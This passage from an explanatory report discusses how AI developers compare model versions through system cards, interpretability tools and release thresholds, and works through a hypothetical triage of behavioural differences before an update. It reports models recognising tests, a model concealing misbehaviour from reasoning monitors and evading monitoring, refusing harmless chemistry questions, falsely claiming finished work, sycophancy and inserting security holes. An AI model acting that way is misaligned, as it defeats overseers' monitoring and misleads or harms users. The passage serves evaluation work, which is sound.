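Anthropic repeated the feature comparison for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with less conclusive results. On three tests of harmful behaviour, features for storytelling became stronger and several features for harmful content became weaker. Anthropic calls the significance unclear, but suggests that the model may increasingly treat the scenarios as fiction. It also reports that a feature for blunt speech grew stronger during training, perhaps because of the training against sycophancy.

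A change between models can look better than it is. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.5 for eight days. When neither model reasoned first, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of scenarios, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the testers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling tests from real use, so its lower rate did not mean it was worse at recognising tests.

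For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic also tried activation oracles and attribution graphs, another tool for looking inside a model. The summaries of its later system cards compare each model with earlier ones in a few plain sentences. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which discourage or lecture the user. Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Anthropic says the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or claim to have finished work that it hadn't.

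OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given the company's programming assistant. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The card also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to see. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. A LessWrong post, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, disputes that some of the apparent improvement is good news.

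Some of the comparisons in the Astra card also favour the newer model because of how the test prompts were chosen. OpenAI built one test from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and another from prompts attackers had written to get past earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random tenth of prompts. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%. OpenAI warns that earlier models are expected to score low on the attack prompts. For a fair comparison, a reviewer needs either a matching test made from the new model's failures or attackers that adapt to each model. OpenAI also used adaptive attackers.

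Comparing system cards from different companies is harder still, because laboratories often test different things, or run the same benchmark with different versions, tools and settings (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*). OpenAI advises against comparing scores even across its own cards, because its graders and datasets change.

In a small update in October 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, with a version meant to be briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Answers to health questions became 12% shorter on average, and their score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 even after an adjustment for length. On a mental health test, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error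 of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real.

OpenAI published these losses in an addendum to the model's system card, which it had not done for the GPT-4o update. But according to a review that Infobae cites, the announcement included no example conversations and no comparison showing how much the flattery had decreased.

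### What triggers a new assessment

Developers reserve their most thorough tests for models that might have dangerous new abilities. In 2025, OpenAI checked for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, only in models that might advance the frontier. An update to a model's personality would be unlikely to qualify, and OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle.

Measured capability can trigger closer scrutiny, but the decision usually involves judgement. Under the policy that applied to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first ran "rule-out" tests, on which a low score shows that a model is below a danger threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of AI research tasks, just above the cut-off of 0.6, so that test could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also had 18 technical staff, most of them among its heaviest users of Claude Code, try the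 model on their own research tasks. None of them thought it could fully replace a junior researcher. The final decision belonged to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

Anthropic's more recent system cards rely on comparisons with models it has already assessed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't go beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that Opus 5 doesn't go beyond Claude Fable 5 and has no new concerning alignment properties. This reasoning works for abilities, because a weaker model should add little danger, but not for tendencies, because a less able model can still be more dishonest. The claim about alignment therefore needs its own evidence.

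In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that each new model does a little better and the company decides by feel whether it has crossed a line. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work teams did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. He agrees that this didn't cross the threshold, but wants to know what number would have. Comparing a model only with its predecessor can also miss a slow drift. A bad tendency that grows by a tenth with every release more than doubles after eight releases, even though no single diff looks alarming.

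A new version can also prompt a new report. OpenAI published an addendum for its October update to Luna 22 days after the earlier version, keeping the same risk classification and safeguards. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared versions of ChatGPT's default model after an update meant to improve its answers to people in distress. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

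In the European Union, training compute matters more. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the provider of such a model has extra duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat any changes a developer makes to its model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under that reading, an update like OpenAI's in April 2025 would not create a new model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning with 1% of that compute could completely change a model's manner without triggering those duties.

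The EU AI Act requires developers to assess risk throughout a model's life. Under the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, developers should update their report when a change undermines the earlier safety argument. The code also allows lighter treatment of a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, which implies some comparison between the two. Neither the guidelines nor the code requires a search for unexpected changes in behaviour between versions, so developers decide whether to run one.

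### Working through a list of differences

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release an update in a week. Its tools have found 120 candidate differences after merging duplicates, and two reviewers have 40 hours each. A quick look at a few answers from each version takes ten minutes per candidate, or 20 hours for the whole list. A full check with new prompts takes six hours per candidate, so the reviewers can fully check ten in the remaining 60 hours.

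Longer lists would use up the available time before any full check began. Claude flagged 351 of the features exclusive to Llama in the comparison with Qwen, and reading those alone would take nearly 60 hours.

Four of the 120 candidates look like this after the quick look:

| Candidate difference | Severity | Share of conversations where it can occur | Rate there, old version | Rate there, new version | Extra cases per million answers |
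|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws more tables | Low | 100% | 1% | 14% | 130,000 |
| Leaves out the main flaw in a user's own plan | Medium | 0.5% | 9% | 34% | 1,250 |
| Refuses harmless chemistry questions | Medium | 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 60 |
| Supports stopping a prescribed medicine without suggesting a doctor | High | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5 |

It is safer to rank the differences by severity first, and by frequency only within each level, than to multiply severity by frequency. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 for the three levels of severity, multiplying gives the tables a score of 130,000, ahead of the flawed plans at 125,000 and the medicines at 50,000. Slightly different weights would reverse the order, and nobody can say how many unwanted tables are as bad as one patient who stops treatment. When severity comes first, the medicines get the first full check, followed by the plans and the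 chemistry questions, and the tables need only a line in the release notes.

The quick look can also misjudge a candidate, so a second reviewer could repeat it on 20 of the 110 that didn't get a full check. This takes a little over three hours, half as long as a full check. If the second reviewer finds no mistakes, the share of misjudged candidates is probably below 14%, which means up to about 15 of the 110 could still be misjudged. The reviewers should therefore treat the candidates without a full check as unknown, and keep the list for anyone investigating a complaint later.

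### A rare but serious difference

The medicine candidate adds only five cases per million answers, but that would be 2,500 extra cases a week if 500 million people each received one answer a week.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, the reviewers need roughly 1,000 answers from each version to questions about stopping a medicine. Finding that many in ordinary traffic would take two million answers per version, so the reviewers should write the questions themselves. If an LLM judge wrongly flags 1% of answers, about 20 of the roughly 30 flagged answers will be false alarms. A person can read all 30 in about an hour.

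If the difference is real, and the company has traced the cause and can accept the delay, it could remove the cause and retrain. It could instead add an instruction to the system prompt. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose answers to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. Anthropic says that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems, and that it is working on fixing them through training. Such a patch probably doesn't protect people who use the model through another company's product, which supplies its own instructions. The reviewers should repeat the test with the patch. If 1,000 new answers contain no bad case, the rate is probably below 0.3%.

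A gradual release would be a weak safeguard here. If 1% of users got the new version first, there would be only about 25 extra cases a week, and people who want to stop a treatment may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that supports them. OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness. Withdrawing the model later would not undo the harm. If the company took four days to notice and restore the old version, about as long as OpenAI took in April 2025, some 1,400 people would already have received the bad advice.

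The company should also compare the new version's faults with those of the version it would replace. Suppose the diff also shows that the new version misses signs of a medical emergency in 10 answers per million, while the old one misses them in 20. Per million answers, the old version would then give bad advice about medicines in five fewer cases but miss ten more emergencies. If the patch works, the company should release the new version with it. If it doesn't, the choice is harder, which the company couldn't see from a list of only the new version's faults.

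The company should hold the release after a single confirmed case of a very serious behaviour, such as inserting a security hole into a customer's code. Anthropic points out that a model will receive far more requests after release than during testing, so testers could miss a harmful behaviour that occurs rarely. Suppose testers find one security hole in 10,000 coding answers from the new version, and the old version has never produced any. The new version's true rate could plausibly be between about 2.5 and 560 per million, which would mean between about 1,300 and 280,000 security holes over 500 million coding answers. Amplification could help the company narrow that range, and the company should keep the old version in service while it investigates.
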